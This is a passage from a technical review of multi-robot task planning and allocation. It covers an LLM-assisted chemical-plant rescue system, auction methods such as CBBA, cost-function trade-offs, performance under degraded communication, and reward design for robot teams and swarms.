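The main simulation used a plant one kilometre square and 40 robots, a mix of helicopters, drones, and legged, tracked and wheeled machines (the supplement describes a platform of 20). In 11 minutes the system handled 41 tasks: 16 rescues, 11 fires, 5 repairs, 5 leaks and 4 explorations. It split them into 155 subtasks, and the robots followed every ordering constraint. The system also adapted its plans to what the robots found. For one gas fire, the preferred plan needed a metal mesh, but a drone searched for two minutes without finding one. The system then switched to water, which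 the drone located within 35 seconds.

A single operator supervised all this and performed 140 actions, or about one every five seconds. That rate is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' description of the operator's involvement as sparse. They also report that average interactions fell by 77% compared with manual planning, from 3.49 to 0.79, but they don't make clear what the average is taken over. In the 11-minute run, the operator performed 3.4 actions per task. The abstract also claims a 49% cut in physiological stress, but in the body of the paper, 49% is the fall in workload that 18 volunteers reported on a questionnaire. Stress measured through heart rate and skin response fell by 11.2%.

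### How much the logic contributed

Chen and colleagues compared their system with seven others, including the one from the apple example, on a version of the mission with more tasks. Their system completed 96% of tasks on average, compared with 76% for the best of the others. It also finished more tasks, 72.6 against 31.3 for the runner-up, which combines an LLM with a dependency graph and an optimiser.

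The success rate of end-to-end planners, in which an LLM writes every robot's actions directly, is uncertain. The text puts it "below 26%", but the abstract also gives 26% as the relative improvement from 76% to 96%. The sentence in the text compares these planners with the best baseline in a confusing way, and its 26% may be meant as a difference rather than a success rate.

Chen and colleagues sorted failures into wrong order, wrong subtasks and wrong assignment to robots. For the end-to-end planners, wrong assignments made up 44% of failures and wrong subtasks 40%, which leaves about 16% for wrong order, the kind of error that temporal logic rules out. Their own system failed once, when generating subtasks. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from the optimiser, the plan library, the staged prompts and the operator.

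They also removed parts of the system one at a time. Plan quality here measures how closely the plans match those of experts.

| Version | Plan quality | Tasks finished | Planning time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 9.8 | 97.6 | 15.2 |
| Without the plan library | 5.4 | 47.3 | 4.3 |
| Without the operator | 5.9 | 57.4 | 2.5 |
| Without the analysis of the retrieved case | 7.1 | 65.1 | 2.7 |
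| Without the guide to dependencies | 7.8 | 69.7 | 3.6 |

Removing the operator cut the number of finished tasks by about 40%, and removing the library cut it by half. The reported planning success rate stayed at 100% in every version, even as plan quality fell to 5.4, so the success rate evidently misses much of what the experts cared about. Every version included the temporal logic, so the experiment doesn't show how much the logic added.

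### Errors that the logic cannot catch

The automaton excludes forbidden orders of tasks if the formula is right and the robots' reports are accurate, but it does not protect against a missing or wrong formula. One emergency plan in the supplement deals with a leak of hydrogen sulphide, a poisonous and flammable gas. The plan is for robots to inspect the area and then, "if feasible, safely ignite the gas". The formula requires an inspection followed by either ignition or adsorption (trapping the gas on a material such as activated carbon), but it omits both "if feasible" and "safely". Chen and colleagues also allow gas leaks and damaged tanks to be handled at the same time, so the formula permits one group to ignite the gas while another repairs a tank next to it. The LLM or the operator might prevent this, but the automaton would not register a violation.

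A formula can also fail to express what its writers meant. Chen and colleagues explain that robots must deal with burning alkane gas before burning liquid, but the clause they print has the form "gas fire until response to the liquid fire". In standard temporal logic, "A until B" is satisfied immediately if B is already true, so the clause allows the robots to start with the liquid. The accompanying task graph does put the gas fire first, so the robots may have kept to the intended order anyway. Still, experts wrote this formula, and few fire officers could spot the difference.

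Misread scenes are a separate problem, because the automaton works only with labels for what is in the plant. In one case the system labelled green smoke as a resource, and an expert changed the label to a toxic gas fire. Without that correction, no rule about fires would have applied to it. In another, the system mislabelled a container of disinfectant as a fire extinguisher, and the robots could not have completed a rescue until somebody corrected the label. Much of the operator's work in the 11-minute run was identifying and verifying such objects. The formulas and the plan library each held part of the objective, and the operator had to keep both consistent with what was actually on the site.

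The field test took place in a model industrial plant measuring 16 by 14 metres. Three operators supervised two drones, four wheeled robots and two legged robots. The team completed all eight tasks in ten minutes, with about 50 operator actions per trial. Conditions were favourable. A motion-capture system helped the robots locate themselves, and the design assumes that communication is uninterrupted and that the robots reliably carry out actions such as fetching water.

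In the supplement, Chen and colleagues give rescues priority over all other tasks. Seven minutes into the field trial, a wheeled robot fighting a fire found an injured person. No robot in its group could perform a rescue, so the central computer passed the task to another group, which was also fighting a fire. The system placed the rescue after that fire in the group's list, and the robots began it 70 seconds later, once the fire was out. The priority rule affected the order of waiting tasks but did not interrupt one already under way. Chen and colleagues report a success rate of 100%, though a fire officer might have wanted the robots to leave the fire at once.

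## Deciding which robot does what

In the chemical-plant system of Chen and colleagues, the language model proposed subtasks and an optimiser assigned them to robots. Many teams have no central computer to run an optimiser, so the robots divide the work themselves, usually by bidding for it. Both methods need a number that measures how good each assignment is. This number stands in for the operator's objective, and a team can score very well on it while doing something the operator did not want.

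### The standard classification

Gerkey and Matarić (2004), in *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*, define a task as a subgoal that is necessary for the overall goal and that robots can achieve independently of the other subgoals. They classify allocation problems by whether a robot can do one task at a time or several, whether a task needs one robot or several, and whether the program assigns only the robots' next tasks or plans a schedule. Most mobile robots can do only one task at a time, which leaves four common cases:

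| Robots per task | What each robot receives | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Its next task | One room for each camera robot | Exact solution in under a second for 300 robots and 300 tasks |
| One | A schedule | A list of rooms for each camera robot | Strongly NP-hard |
| Several | Its next task | Pairs of robots, each lifting one beam | Strongly NP-hard |
| Several | A schedule | A list of beams for changing pairs of robots | Strongly NP-hard |

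"Strongly NP-hard" means, in practice, that nobody knows a method that solves every large instance exactly in a reasonable time, so engineers settle for approximations. The first case is easy even on old hardware, such as the 700 MHz Pentium III on which Gerkey and Matarić timed it.

Their definition of a task does not cover the gas rule, because checking room 12 and searching it are not independent. An engineer could merge them into one task for two robots, but the program would then have to estimate how well each possible pair would do the combined job, which is no easier. *A comprehensive taxonomy for multi-robot task allocation* extends the classification to dependent tasks. *Task Allocation using a Team of Robots* (Aziz, Pal and colleagues, 2022) summarises the taxonomy's four classes: no dependencies, dependencies within one robot's schedule, dependencies across several robots' schedules,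 and complex dependencies, where the team also has to choose how to split the tasks. The gas rule is in the third class, and an ordinary search is in the second because a robot's travel time to a room depends on which room it visited before.

Ideally, a program would compare assignments by how well the whole mission would go, but this is hard to measure while the mission is running. Each robot therefore estimates a utility for each task, which Gerkey and Matarić define as expected quality minus expected cost. A quality of 20 with a cost of 10 gives the same utility as a quality of 15 with a cost of 5. A thorough search that drains the battery can therefore score the same as a quick, cursory one, though the fire officer would probably prefer one of them. Anything that matters to the mission but is missing from the utility is an externality, a term from economics, and Gerkey and Matarić warn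 that its effects "can be detrimental, if not catastrophic". For example, a blocked exit is an externality if each robot's utility covers only its own rooms and battery.

### Bidding for a bundle

Choi, Brunet and How (2009) introduced the Consensus-Based Bundle Algorithm (CBBA) in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*. It is now a standard method for teams without a central computer. Each robot keeps a table of the highest bid it knows of for each task and the robot that made it. The robots alternate between two phases.

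In the first phase, a robot builds a bundle of tasks. Its bid for each task is the amount that task would add to its score, given the tasks it already has. It compares its bids with those in its table and, of the tasks where its own bid wins, adds the one it bid highest on. It then recalculates its bids and repeats the process until its bundle is full or it cannot outbid anybody. The bundle lists tasks in the order the robot added them, which may differ from the order it will visit them in.

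In the second phase, the robots send their tables to their neighbours, and the higher bid for each task wins. Neighbours pass the results on, so the robots do not all have to be within radio range of one another. A robot that loses a task removes it from its bundle. It also releases every task it added after that one, because it calculated those bids assuming it would also do the lost task.

Suppose two camera robots are bidding for rooms A, B and C. Robot 1 bids 10 for A, then 8 for B, then 5 for C. Robot 2 bids 9 for B, then 6 for C. When they exchange tables, robot 1 keeps A and loses B and C. But it had calculated its bid of 5 for C as if it would also search B. With only A in its bundle, C would add 7 to its score, so in the next round it bids 7 and beats robot 2's bid of 6. The auction ends with robot 1 assigned A and C and robot 2 assigned B. Both tables show which robot has each room,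 but not why the officer wants the rooms searched or what would count as a good search.

### Why the result is at least half as good as the best

CBBA comes with a guarantee: its allocation has at least half the value of the best possible one, provided the score meets two conditions. Adding a task must never lower the score, and the gain from a task must never grow as the robot takes on more tasks. The second condition is called submodularity, or diminishing returns. If *f*(*A*) is the score for a set of tasks *A*, and *B* contains everything in *A* and possibly more, then for any further task *x*

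*f*(*A* ∪ {*x*}) − *f*(*A*) ≥ *f*(*B* ∪ {*x*}) − *f*(*B*).

Robot 1's bids for room C fit this condition. Room C adds 7 to the robot's score when the robot has only room A, and 5 when it has both A and B.

The loss of up to half comes from taking the highest bid first. Suppose each robot may take only one room. Robot 1 can search room D for a value of 10 or room E for a value of 9, while robot 2 can reach only D, for a value of 9. Robot 1 wins D with the highest bid, robot 2 gets nothing, and the total is 10. If robot 1 had taken E and left D to robot 2, the total would have been 18. If both 9s were 9.99, the auction's total would be barely more than half of the best total.

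This is a worst case, and Gerkey and Matarić mention anecdotal evidence that taking the best bid first usually works extremely well. Their guarantee falls to a third of the best total when tasks appear one at a time and robots cannot switch once assigned. In that case, no method can guarantee more without a forecast of the tasks to come.

### When one task raises the value of another

Diminishing returns don't hold when one task makes another possible. In *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards*, Rossano, Lim and How (2025) use the example of a disaster site where a search robot may find debris in its way and need a larger robot to clear it.

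Suppose the debris robot has time for one job. Clearing the doorway of a hospital ward is worth 10 in itself, and clearing a car park is worth 11. Searching the ward is worth 100, but only if the doorway is clear, so the search adds nothing to the team's score until the clearing task is in the plan. An auction that takes the highest bid first sends the debris robot to the car park, and the team scores 11 instead of 110. If the search were worth 1,000, the team would get about 1% of the best total. The share keeps shrinking as the search's value rises, so the auction no longer guarantees any fixed fraction of the best total.

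Whitten, Johnson and colleagues extended CBBA to tasks whose value depends on whether, or when, another robot does something else. Their robots can bid pessimistically or optimistically. A pessimistic camera robot bids for room 12 only once a gas robot has claimed the gas check there. An optimistic one bids first and gives up the room if no gas robot then claims the check. An engineer has to list these dependencies beforehand, which is possible for the gas rule but not for debris that nobody knows about yet.

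Rossano and colleagues' method uses probabilities instead. A central auctioneer values each bid by how much it would change the whole team's expected reward, and a debris robot gets credit for working near searches that may need it. In their example, the robot skips the nearest pile of debris for one within reach of both search sites. In simulated relief missions with deadlines, the method raised the expected mission value by up to 15% compared with sending spare robots to the uncertain sites in advance. However, it again requires one computer to gather every robot's plans, which CBBA was meant to avoid.

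### The choice of cost

Even when all the tasks are independent, the allocator needs a definition of a good result. Aziz and colleagues list several common ones, including the lowest total cost and the lowest maximum cost for any single robot. These two definitions can produce opposite plans.

Two robots might start in a straight corridor, one at 0 metres and the other at 20. Three casualties lie at 5, 8 and 11 metres. Both robots travel one metre per unit of time.

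| Plan | Total travel | Longest route | Times at which robots reach casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| First robot visits all three | 11 | 11 | 5, 8, 11 |
| First robot visits two, second robot visits one | 17 | 9 | 5, 8, 9 |

The plan with the least total travel sends only the first robot. The plan that keeps the longest single route as short as possible uses both robots, which drive six more metres in total but reach the last casualty two units sooner. A fire officer who said "find them quickly" almost certainly wanted the second plan. But an engineer might reasonably have chosen to minimise total travel, which saves battery power and keeps a robot in reserve, and the officer would then get the first plan.

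Which robot goes to which casualty may depend on one line of the bidding program. Suppose the robots auction the casualties one at a time and the lowest bid wins. If each robot bids the distance that a casualty would add to its route, the first robot wins all three with bids of 5, 3 and 3. If each robot instead bids the total length of its route including the new casualty, the first robot wins the first two with bids of 5 and 8, but its bid of 11 for the third loses to the second robot's bid of 9. In *Auction-Based Multi-Robot Routing*, Lagoudakis, Markakis and colleagues analysed a range of such bidding rules and proved guarantees for different team objectives. Their results help an engineer who already knows which objective the operator wants.

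Total travel also causes trouble for CBBA itself, because casualties who lie close together share most of the trip. If each casualty is worth 30 minus the travel it adds, the first robot bids 25 for the casualty at 5 metres, then 27 for each of the next two, because it will already be nearby. The second robot starts from the other end and bids 21 for the casualty at 11 metres, then 27 for each of the other two. Their bids go up as their bundles grow, so the condition for the guarantee fails. When they exchange tables, the second robot has the higher bid for the casualty at 5 metres, and the first robot has the higher bid for the one at 11. Each robot has lost the casualty it started with, so it releases the rest of its bundle and begins again, and the auction may never settle.

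Johnson, Choi and colleagues solve this problem in *Allowing Non-Submodular Score Functions in Distributed Task Allocation*. Each robot ranks tasks by its true scores but announces bids that look as if returns were diminishing. A simple way to do this is to cap each announced bid at the previous one in the bundle. The first robot then announces 25 for all three casualties and the second announces 21, so the first robot wins them all, which gives the least total travel.

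In *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems*, Rodriguez, Koenig and colleagues (2026) measured how far CBBA falls short of the best possible total travel. They ran 4,000 simulated layouts with 5 to 20 robots and divided the shortest possible total distance by each method's total. CBBA's median was 81% to 84%, so its robots typically drove about a fifth further than necessary. A method that bids for groups of neighbouring tasks reached about 97%. All the robots could communicate perfectly, which favours both methods. In the paper's example of an optimal plan, for 10 robots and 25 tasks, some of the robots never move. An operator who sees parked robots may think something has broken, even though the plan is optimal under the cost function.

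What the robots optimise can also be further from the stated aim. In *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, Aznar, Pujol and Díez (2026) aim to complete as many tasks as possible before they expire, but their formula for a task's utility is essentially one divided by its distance from the robot, so one task a metre away is worth more than nine tasks ten metres away. In their simulations the team still completed about as many tasks as teams that communicated far more, so distance was a workable substitute there. Distance would be a poor substitute in a building where the casualties with the least time left are farthest from the robots.

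### Robots with different information

So far every robot has had the same information. When messages go missing, robots can follow the same rule and still end up with different allocations. In *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, Lott and Honary (2026) tested how much this matters for six allocators. In the core simulations, four robots had to visit ten known targets on an empty grid of 19 by 19 cells. They generated 500 layouts and ran each under 25 communication conditions: one perfect, and eight levels each of random loss, loss in bursts, and signals that fade with distance. Three of the allocators ran in two versions, one for each of the costs above, for a total of 112,500 core simulations.

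In a separate test, Lott and Honary kept the robots still and measured only whether they could agree on an allocation within 500 rounds. They counted an allocation as conflict-free if every target appeared exactly once across the robots' routes, and as stable if it then stayed the same for a set number of rounds. The table shows the results of 100 attempts with half of all messages lost, and the average travel across the 24 imperfect conditions in the core simulations.

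| Allocator | How each robot plans | Conflict-free | Stable | Longest route (steps) | Total travel (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBAA | Bids for one target at a time | not tested | not tested | 26.02 | 96.42 |
| ACBBA | Runs CBBA without waiting for the others | 35 | 9 | 26.91 | 95.73 |
| PI | Claims targets by how little they lengthen its route | 18 | 3 | 29.05 | 105.92 |
| HIPC | Predicts its neighbours' plans, then exchanges claims | 100 | 100 | 25.12 | 66.95 |
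| DMCHBA | Computes the whole team's assignment itself | 100 | 100 | 24.78 | 89.99 |
| DGA | Evolves complete plans for the team | 5 | 4 | 24.49 | 67.22 |

ACBBA was stable in 98 of 100 attempts when every message arrived, compared with only 70 for PI. ACBBA's robots send only the table entries that have changed, so a lost message can leave two robots with different winners recorded for the same target.

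Message loss doesn't affect DMCHBA in this test because its robots send no messages about the allocation. Each robot has the same list of targets and starting positions, runs the same calculation and gets the same answer. HIPC's robots do exchange claims, but they probably also benefit from having identical information, which makes their neighbours' plans easy to predict.

That immunity disappears when robots move and their information about each other goes out of date. Suppose a casualty lies at 11 metres on the corridor, and the rule is that the nearest robot goes. The first robot is at 0, but the second has an old report that places it at 9. The second robot is at 20, but the first has an old report that places it at 12. Each calculates that the other is closer, so neither goes. Old reports can just as easily lead both to go. In the core simulations, where reports of positions and visited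 targets could go missing, DMCHBA's robots repeated each other's work.

DGA almost never produced an agreed plan in the static test, but during missions the longest route travelled by any one robot was shorter with DGA than with any other method, and only HIPC beat it on total travel, by a fraction of a step. In the static test, a robot sends complete plans in fragments, and the receiver can use a plan only if every fragment arrives. With half the messages lost, a five-fragment plan would arrive whole about 3% of the time. During a mission, the robots do not need one agreed plan. Each needs a sensible next target, which a DGA robot can take from the full team plan it already has. It sends only the routes that have changed, and whenever it replans, it repairs its plans using its current list of unvisited targets. Robots can disagree about a later target without harm if they resolve the disagreement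 before one of them gets there.

DGA beat DMCHBA on longest route by only 0.29 steps, but with perfect communication it used 9.6 seconds of computing time per mission on a laptop, while DMCHBA used 0.025. The missions were also easy. There were no obstacles, all the robots were alike, and the messages that prevented collisions always got through. In a real building, a robot that drives halfway down a corridor before discovering a conflict may not be able to turn round.

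Some of the disagreement showed up as repeated visits. With settings meant to minimize the longest route, DGA and HIPC robots each averaged about 1.35 visits per mission to targets another robot had already reached, and DMCHBA robots averaged 1.71. With settings meant to minimize total travel, the averages were 1.15 for DGA, 1.28 for HIPC and 3.41 for PI. A repeated visit wastes time in a search, but it could give a patient a double dose if the robots are delivering medicine.

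Lott and Honary also measured how unevenly the robots shared the work, using the Gini coefficient, which is zero when every robot completes the same number of targets. With the settings for minimising total travel, the coefficient was 0.493 for HIPC and 0.415 for DGA. With those for minimising the longest route, it was 0.267 and 0.246 respectively. If four robots share ten targets, a split of 6, 3, 1 and 0 gives a coefficient of 0.5, and a split of 4, 3, 2 and 1 gives 0.25. As on the corridor, minimising total travel concentrates the work in fewer robots, so one breakdown can leave most of the mission undone.

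### What a robot can detect from where it stands

A robot can detect that it has lost a task as soon as the higher bid reaches it. It can also detect that its own task is going badly. In Rossano and colleagues' method, a robot compares its actual progress in each time step with the progress it expected. Any shortfall lowers a feasibility value that starts at 1:

new feasibility = old feasibility − *β* × (expected progress − observed progress),

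where *β* sets how quickly the value falls. A search robot that meets debris may first look for a way round. While it does so, the falling value raises the estimated chance that it will need help, and the auctioneer can already move a debris robot closer. If the value reaches zero, the system formally adds debris clearing to the task's requirements. Using this early warning raised expected mission value by up to 18% compared with waiting for the formal change.

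Duplicated work is harder to detect. A robot heading to a casualty cannot tell that another robot has already been there unless it receives a message or the first robot left a mark. A task that nobody has taken is harder still to detect, because when no robot reports on a room, another robot may be dealing with it or all of them may have left it out. Lott and Honary's moving robots keep each target on their lists until they reach it or receive a report that another robot has. Lost reports therefore tend to cause repeated visits instead of missed targets, which is sensible when repetition is harmless. In the static test, no robot could tell whether the team's plan was complete, so a separate program had to read all the routes and check.

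No robot can detect that the engineer chose the wrong scoring rule. In the corridor example, the first robot finds all three casualties, the second stays parked as the plan requires, and neither table of bids contains an error. An officer with a map might notice that a robot is idle nine metres from a casualty who is still waiting, but somebody would have to edit the scoring rule to change the plan. In DGA, the score for minimising the longest route is the longest route plus 0.05 times the total travel, and the score for minimising total travel is the total plus 0.05 times the longest route. An engineer can switch between the two by moving the 0.05 to the other term, but the officer could not do so without knowing about that weight.

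## Giving each robot its own reward

In an auction, the robots agree on who does what. Engineers can skip this step by using reinforcement learning, in which each robot has its own reward and learns by trial and error which actions raise it. Nobody assigns room 12 to a camera robot. It goes there only if doing so has earned it a high reward before. The operator's objective affects the robot only through the reward.

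Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, explain why a single learner cannot simply control the whole team. If ten robots can each choose among ten rooms, a central learner faces ten billion joint choices, while a robot that learns by itself faces ten. But robots that learn separately may interfere with each other's work. Wolpert and Tumer therefore ask which individual rewards produce a high team score when the robots pursue them successfully. They compare this problem to economic policy, except that an engineer chooses everything a robot pursues, while a government can only add laws and taxes to what people already want.

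### Factored and learnable rewards

Call the team objective *G*, and let *gᵢ* be the individual utility of robot *i*. Both depend on *z*, the list of what all the robots do. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, call a system factored if, for any two lists *z* and *z′* that differ only in what robot *i* does,

*gᵢ*(*z*) ≥ *gᵢ*(*z′*) exactly when *G*(*z*) ≥ *G*(*z′*).

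When a robot changes its own action, its utility then rises if and only if the team's score rises, so it can't gain at the team's expense.

Wolpert and colleagues measure how learnable a robot's utility is by dividing the utility's sensitivity to that robot's actions by its sensitivity to the other robots' actions. If 100 robots all receive *G* as their reward, the system is factored, but learnability is poor. A robot may choose a good room and still get a lower reward because several others did badly at the same time, so it needs many repetitions to detect its own effect.

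Another natural choice is to split each room's value equally among the robots that search it. The individual rewards then add up to *G*, but the system is still not factored. Suppose two robots can each search room A, worth 10, or room B, worth 4, and a second search of the same room finds nothing new. If both are in A, each receives 5. A robot that moved to B would receive only 4, so both stay, and the team scores 10 instead of 14.

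### The difference a robot makes

The difference utility pays a robot the team's score minus the score the team would have had without it:

*Dᵢ*(*z*) = *G*(*z*) − *G*(*z*₋ᵢ).

Here *z*₋ᵢ is the same list with robot *i* removed. The second term doesn't depend on what robot *i* does. If robot *i* alone changes its action, the second term therefore cancels:

*Dᵢ*(*z*) − *Dᵢ*(*z′*) = *G*(*z*) − *G*(*z′*).

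When a robot changes its action, its difference utility changes by exactly as much as the team's score, *G*, which makes the system factored. The difference utility is usually also far more learnable than *G*, because the subtraction removes most of the other robots' influence.

Now let room B be worth 6, and suppose robot 1 is already in room A.

| Robot 2 searches | Team score | Reward if robots get the room's full value | Difference utility |
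|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 10 | 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Room B | 16 | 6 | 16 − 10 = 6 |

If the engineer rewards each robot with the full value of the room it visits, both robots choose room A and the team scores 10. With the difference utility, they choose different rooms and the team scores 16.

Wolpert and colleagues named this the Wonderful Life Utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. In the general form, the engineer replaces the robot's action with some fixed action instead of removing the robot. Tumer and Wolpert note in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* that a system stays factored whatever the engineer subtracts from *G*, as long as the subtracted term doesn't depend on the robot's own action. They found that, under mild approximations, the most learnable choice is to subtract the average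 score over all the actions the robot might have taken, which gives what they call the Aristocrat Utility. In the table, if robot 2 is equally likely to choose either room, the average is 13, so it gets −3 for room A and +3 for room B. This utility is harder to compute because it needs a score for every alternative action.

Wolpert and colleagues tested these ideas on 168 simulated agents that each choose one of seven nights a week to visit a bar. A night's score is highest with six visitors and falls towards zero as the bar fills. In a typical run after 2,000 weeks, the average weekly score was 13.05 with the Wonderful Life Utility, 6.01 when every agent received *G*, and 3.25 when the visitors shared each night's score equally. Agents that received *G* took 6,500 weeks to reach the best score, more than 30 times as long as with the Wonderful Life Utility. They also needed attendance figures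 for all seven nights, while the Wonderful Life Utility requires only the figure for the night the agent attended.

In the winning pattern, six agents went on each of six nights and the other 132 all went on the seventh. This maximises *G* because it sacrifices one night to absorb the surplus, but few bar owners would be happy with it. Similarly, a fire officer would object if a team searched six rooms well but parked its surplus robots in the exit corridor. If *G* leaves out the corridor, a factored system carries that omission into every robot's reward.

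The choice of what to subtract matters more as teams grow. Tumer and Wolpert assigned one measuring device to each of up to 1,000 agents and let the agents decide which devices to include in a group, so that the devices' errors would cancel out. After 200 time steps, the Aristocrat Utility had outperformed a simple search by a factor of up to twenty. Agents that received *G* struggled to learn. As the number of devices grew, only the Aristocrat Utility improved faster than random selection did.

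### When every robot has the whole objective

A team can get stuck even if every robot's reward is the whole team objective. Suppose robot 1 can search room X or room Y, each worth 1, and robot 2 can search room Y or room Z, which is empty. The best plan sends robot 1 to X and robot 2 to Y, for a score of 2. If robot 1 is in Y and robot 2 is in Z, the score is 1. It stays at 1 if only robot 1 moves to X, and also if only robot 2 moves to Y, because robot 2 then repeats robot 1's search. Neither robot gains by moving alone, whether its reward is *G* or the difference utility.

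When no robot can raise its own utility by changing only its own action, the robots are in what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Factoredness guarantees that no single robot could then improve the team's score either, but two robots changing their actions together might.

A less faithful reward, which gives each robot in a room covered by two robots 0.4 of the room's value, can break the deadlock. Robot 2 now moves to Y because it earns 0.4 there instead of 0. That cuts robot 1's reward for Y from 1 to 0.4, so robot 1 moves to X, and the team scores 2. The new rule is not factored, because robot 2's move raised its own reward without raising *G*.

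*Multiagent Coverage Problems* (Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden, 2017) calculates the possible gains from such rules, and their drawbacks, using two ratios. The price of anarchy is the team's score in the worst equilibrium divided by the best possible score. The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. Both lie between 0 and 1, and higher is better. A rule is rated by its lowest ratio over all possible sets of robots and rooms, because the engineer has to choose the rule before seeing the building.

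In their covering problems, each robot picks one room from its own list, and each covered room counts once. If *j* robots are in a room worth *v*, each receives *v* × *f*(*j*), so the engineer chooses only the function *f*. The table gives the results when any number of robots may pick the same room. The figures for equal shares follow from Ramaswamy and colleagues' formulas.

| Reward rule | *f*(1), *f*(2), *f*(3), … | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
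|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 1, 0.5, 0.333, … | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Difference utility | 1, 0, 0, … | 0.5 | 1 |
| Best local rule for the worst case | 1, 0.418, 0.254, … | 1 − 1/*e* ≈ 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Rule that switches on extra information | either of the two rules above | 0.63 | 1 |

Giving every robot *G* itself also has a price of anarchy of 0.5, and the deadlock over rooms X, Y and Z is already as bad as that gets. For the local rules, the formula is

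price of anarchy = 1 / (1 + *χ*),

where, with no limit on crowding, *χ* is essentially the largest value of *j* × *f*(*j*) − *f*(*j* + 1) for any number of robots *j*. Under the difference utility, *χ* is 1 − 0 = 1, which gives one half. The best local rule makes all these values equal: 1 − 0.418 and 2 × 0.418 − 0.254 both come to 0.582, and 1/1.582 is 0.63. Lowering any one of them would raise another.

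This is better than the half that the standard auction guarantees, though for a somewhat different problem. Unless P equals NP, it also matches the best guarantee any fast central algorithm can offer when all the robots have the same list, so deciding locally does not lower the worst-case guarantee.

The best local rule can lower the team's score in easier cases. In the earlier example, rooms A and B are worth 10 and 4. Under this rule, a second robot in A receives 4.18 but would receive only 4 in B. Splitting up is therefore not an equilibrium, and both robots stay in A, where the team scores 10 out of a possible 14. Ramaswamy and colleagues prove that if any local rule whose share never grows with the number of robots guarantees more than half the best possible score in the worst equilibrium, it can't guarantee that the best plan is an equilibrium.

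Giving each robot one more piece of information removes the trade-off. Each robot compares the most valuable uncovered room on its own list with the most valuable uncovered room on the lists of robots it could relieve, either directly or through a chain of replacements. It uses the difference utility if the room on its own list is at least as valuable, and the reduced shares otherwise. In the deadlock, robot 2 learns that room X is uncovered and that robot 1 could go there, so it accepts a reduced share of Y and frees robot 1 to leave. With rooms A and B, the only uncovered room is on the robot's own list, so it uses the difference utility and goes to B. The robots have to pass these values along the chain, and Ramaswamy and colleagues leave open whether less information would be enough.

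### What the guarantees assume

*Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden, 2018) extended this method to objectives in which extra robots still help, for instance because each robot might fail. A computer can quickly find the best reward rule for such an objective, but the guarantees still rest on several assumptions.

The first is that the robots settle into an equilibrium. In the second part of their work, Paccagnan and Marden (2018) describe a simple way to get there. The robots take turns, and each chooses its best action given what the others are doing. This process always ends, but it may take very long, because finding an equilibrium is computationally hard in general. The robots also can't all move at once, or they may never settle. For example, two robots in room A under the difference utility would each gain 6 by moving to B, but if both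 move, each would then gain 10 by going back.

Each robot must also know the value of every room on its list and how many robots are in each one, and the values must not change while the team settles. Robots with old reports of each other's positions don't know the current counts.

The guarantees of 0.5 and 0.63 require *G* to be a sum over rooms in which each room's contribution depends only on how many robots are there. A search for casualties roughly fits. The gas rule doesn't, because it depends on which kind of robot entered first. The clear exit doesn't either, because the danger comes from robots leaving many different rooms. An engineer can still compute a difference utility for such conditions, since the cancellation works for any *G*, but the guarantees won't apply.

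No robot can tell from its own reward that the team is in a bad equilibrium. In the deadlock, neither robot can increase its reward by acting alone. An observer with *G* and a map of the building could see that the work in room X was still not done.

### Robots that cannot measure the team's score

Members of a swarm usually can't compute *G*. *Swarms can be rational* (Kaminka, 2025) describes robots that carry items to a nest and meet other robots leaving it. The incoming robots should usually back off. But if their reward is their own working time, backing off lowers it, so they push forward and block the entrance.

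Kaminka's solution replaces the number of items collected with time, which every robot can measure. After each collision, a robot calculates

*βP* − *αC* − (*n* − 1)(*α* + *β*)*C̄*.

*C* is the time the robot spent resolving the collision and *P* is the time it then worked undisturbed. The constants *β* and *α* convert working time into gains and collision time into losses. The first two terms are the robot's own contribution. The last term estimates its effect on the *n* − 1 robots it can sense nearby, on the assumption that without this robot there would have been no collision and each neighbour would have gained *β* per second instead of losing *α*. The robot has no data on how long its neighbours were held up, so it uses *C̄*, the average length of its own past collisions.

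With that substitution, a robot that regularly forces its way through can underestimate how much time its neighbours lost, because it records only short collisions even if they stayed stuck long after it had gone. Even if all the robots did receive the collective reward, only some of their equilibria would maximise it, as the example with rooms X, Y and Z shows. Kaminka's statement that their equilibrium would maximise it is therefore too strong.

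The experimental results are mixed. *Heterogeneous foraging swarms can be better* (Kaminka and Douchan, 2025) starts from an older reward based on the share of time a robot loses to collisions. Under that reward, robots often improved their own scores at the expense of others, and the swarm as a whole did worse. Kaminka and Douchan derived a version that includes a robot's estimated effect on other robots and tested it in a warehouse simulator. With a standard learning algorithm, the older, selfish reward beat every version of the new one. With an algorithm that gives more weight to longer intervals, one of the new versions won. The ranking also depended on how the robots estimated what would have happened without them.

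In hour-long tabletop trials, small cylindrical robots each learned whether to evade others briefly or for ten seconds. A swarm of four did best when all the robots evaded briefly, but a swarm of eight did best with a mix of the two methods. Identical robots with identical reward functions can therefore end up with different habits, so an engineer who inspects one won't necessarily learn how the rest behave.

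*Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (Shtossel and Kaminka, 2026) compared the difference reward with a selfish one, using 4 to 36 simulated robots that trained for twelve simulated hours. A learning method that stores a separate entry for each of 256 combinations of sensor readings did dramatically worse with the selfish reward. A simpler method, which needs only 16 entries and so fits on cheap robots, did equally well with either. How much a well-aligned reward matters evidently depends on the learning method, though Shtossel and Kaminka have no explanation for this.

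### Dividing the credit

Multi-agent credit assignment is the general problem of working out how much each member contributed to a team's result. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) points out that individual rewards can be added up into a team score but cannot be recovered from it.

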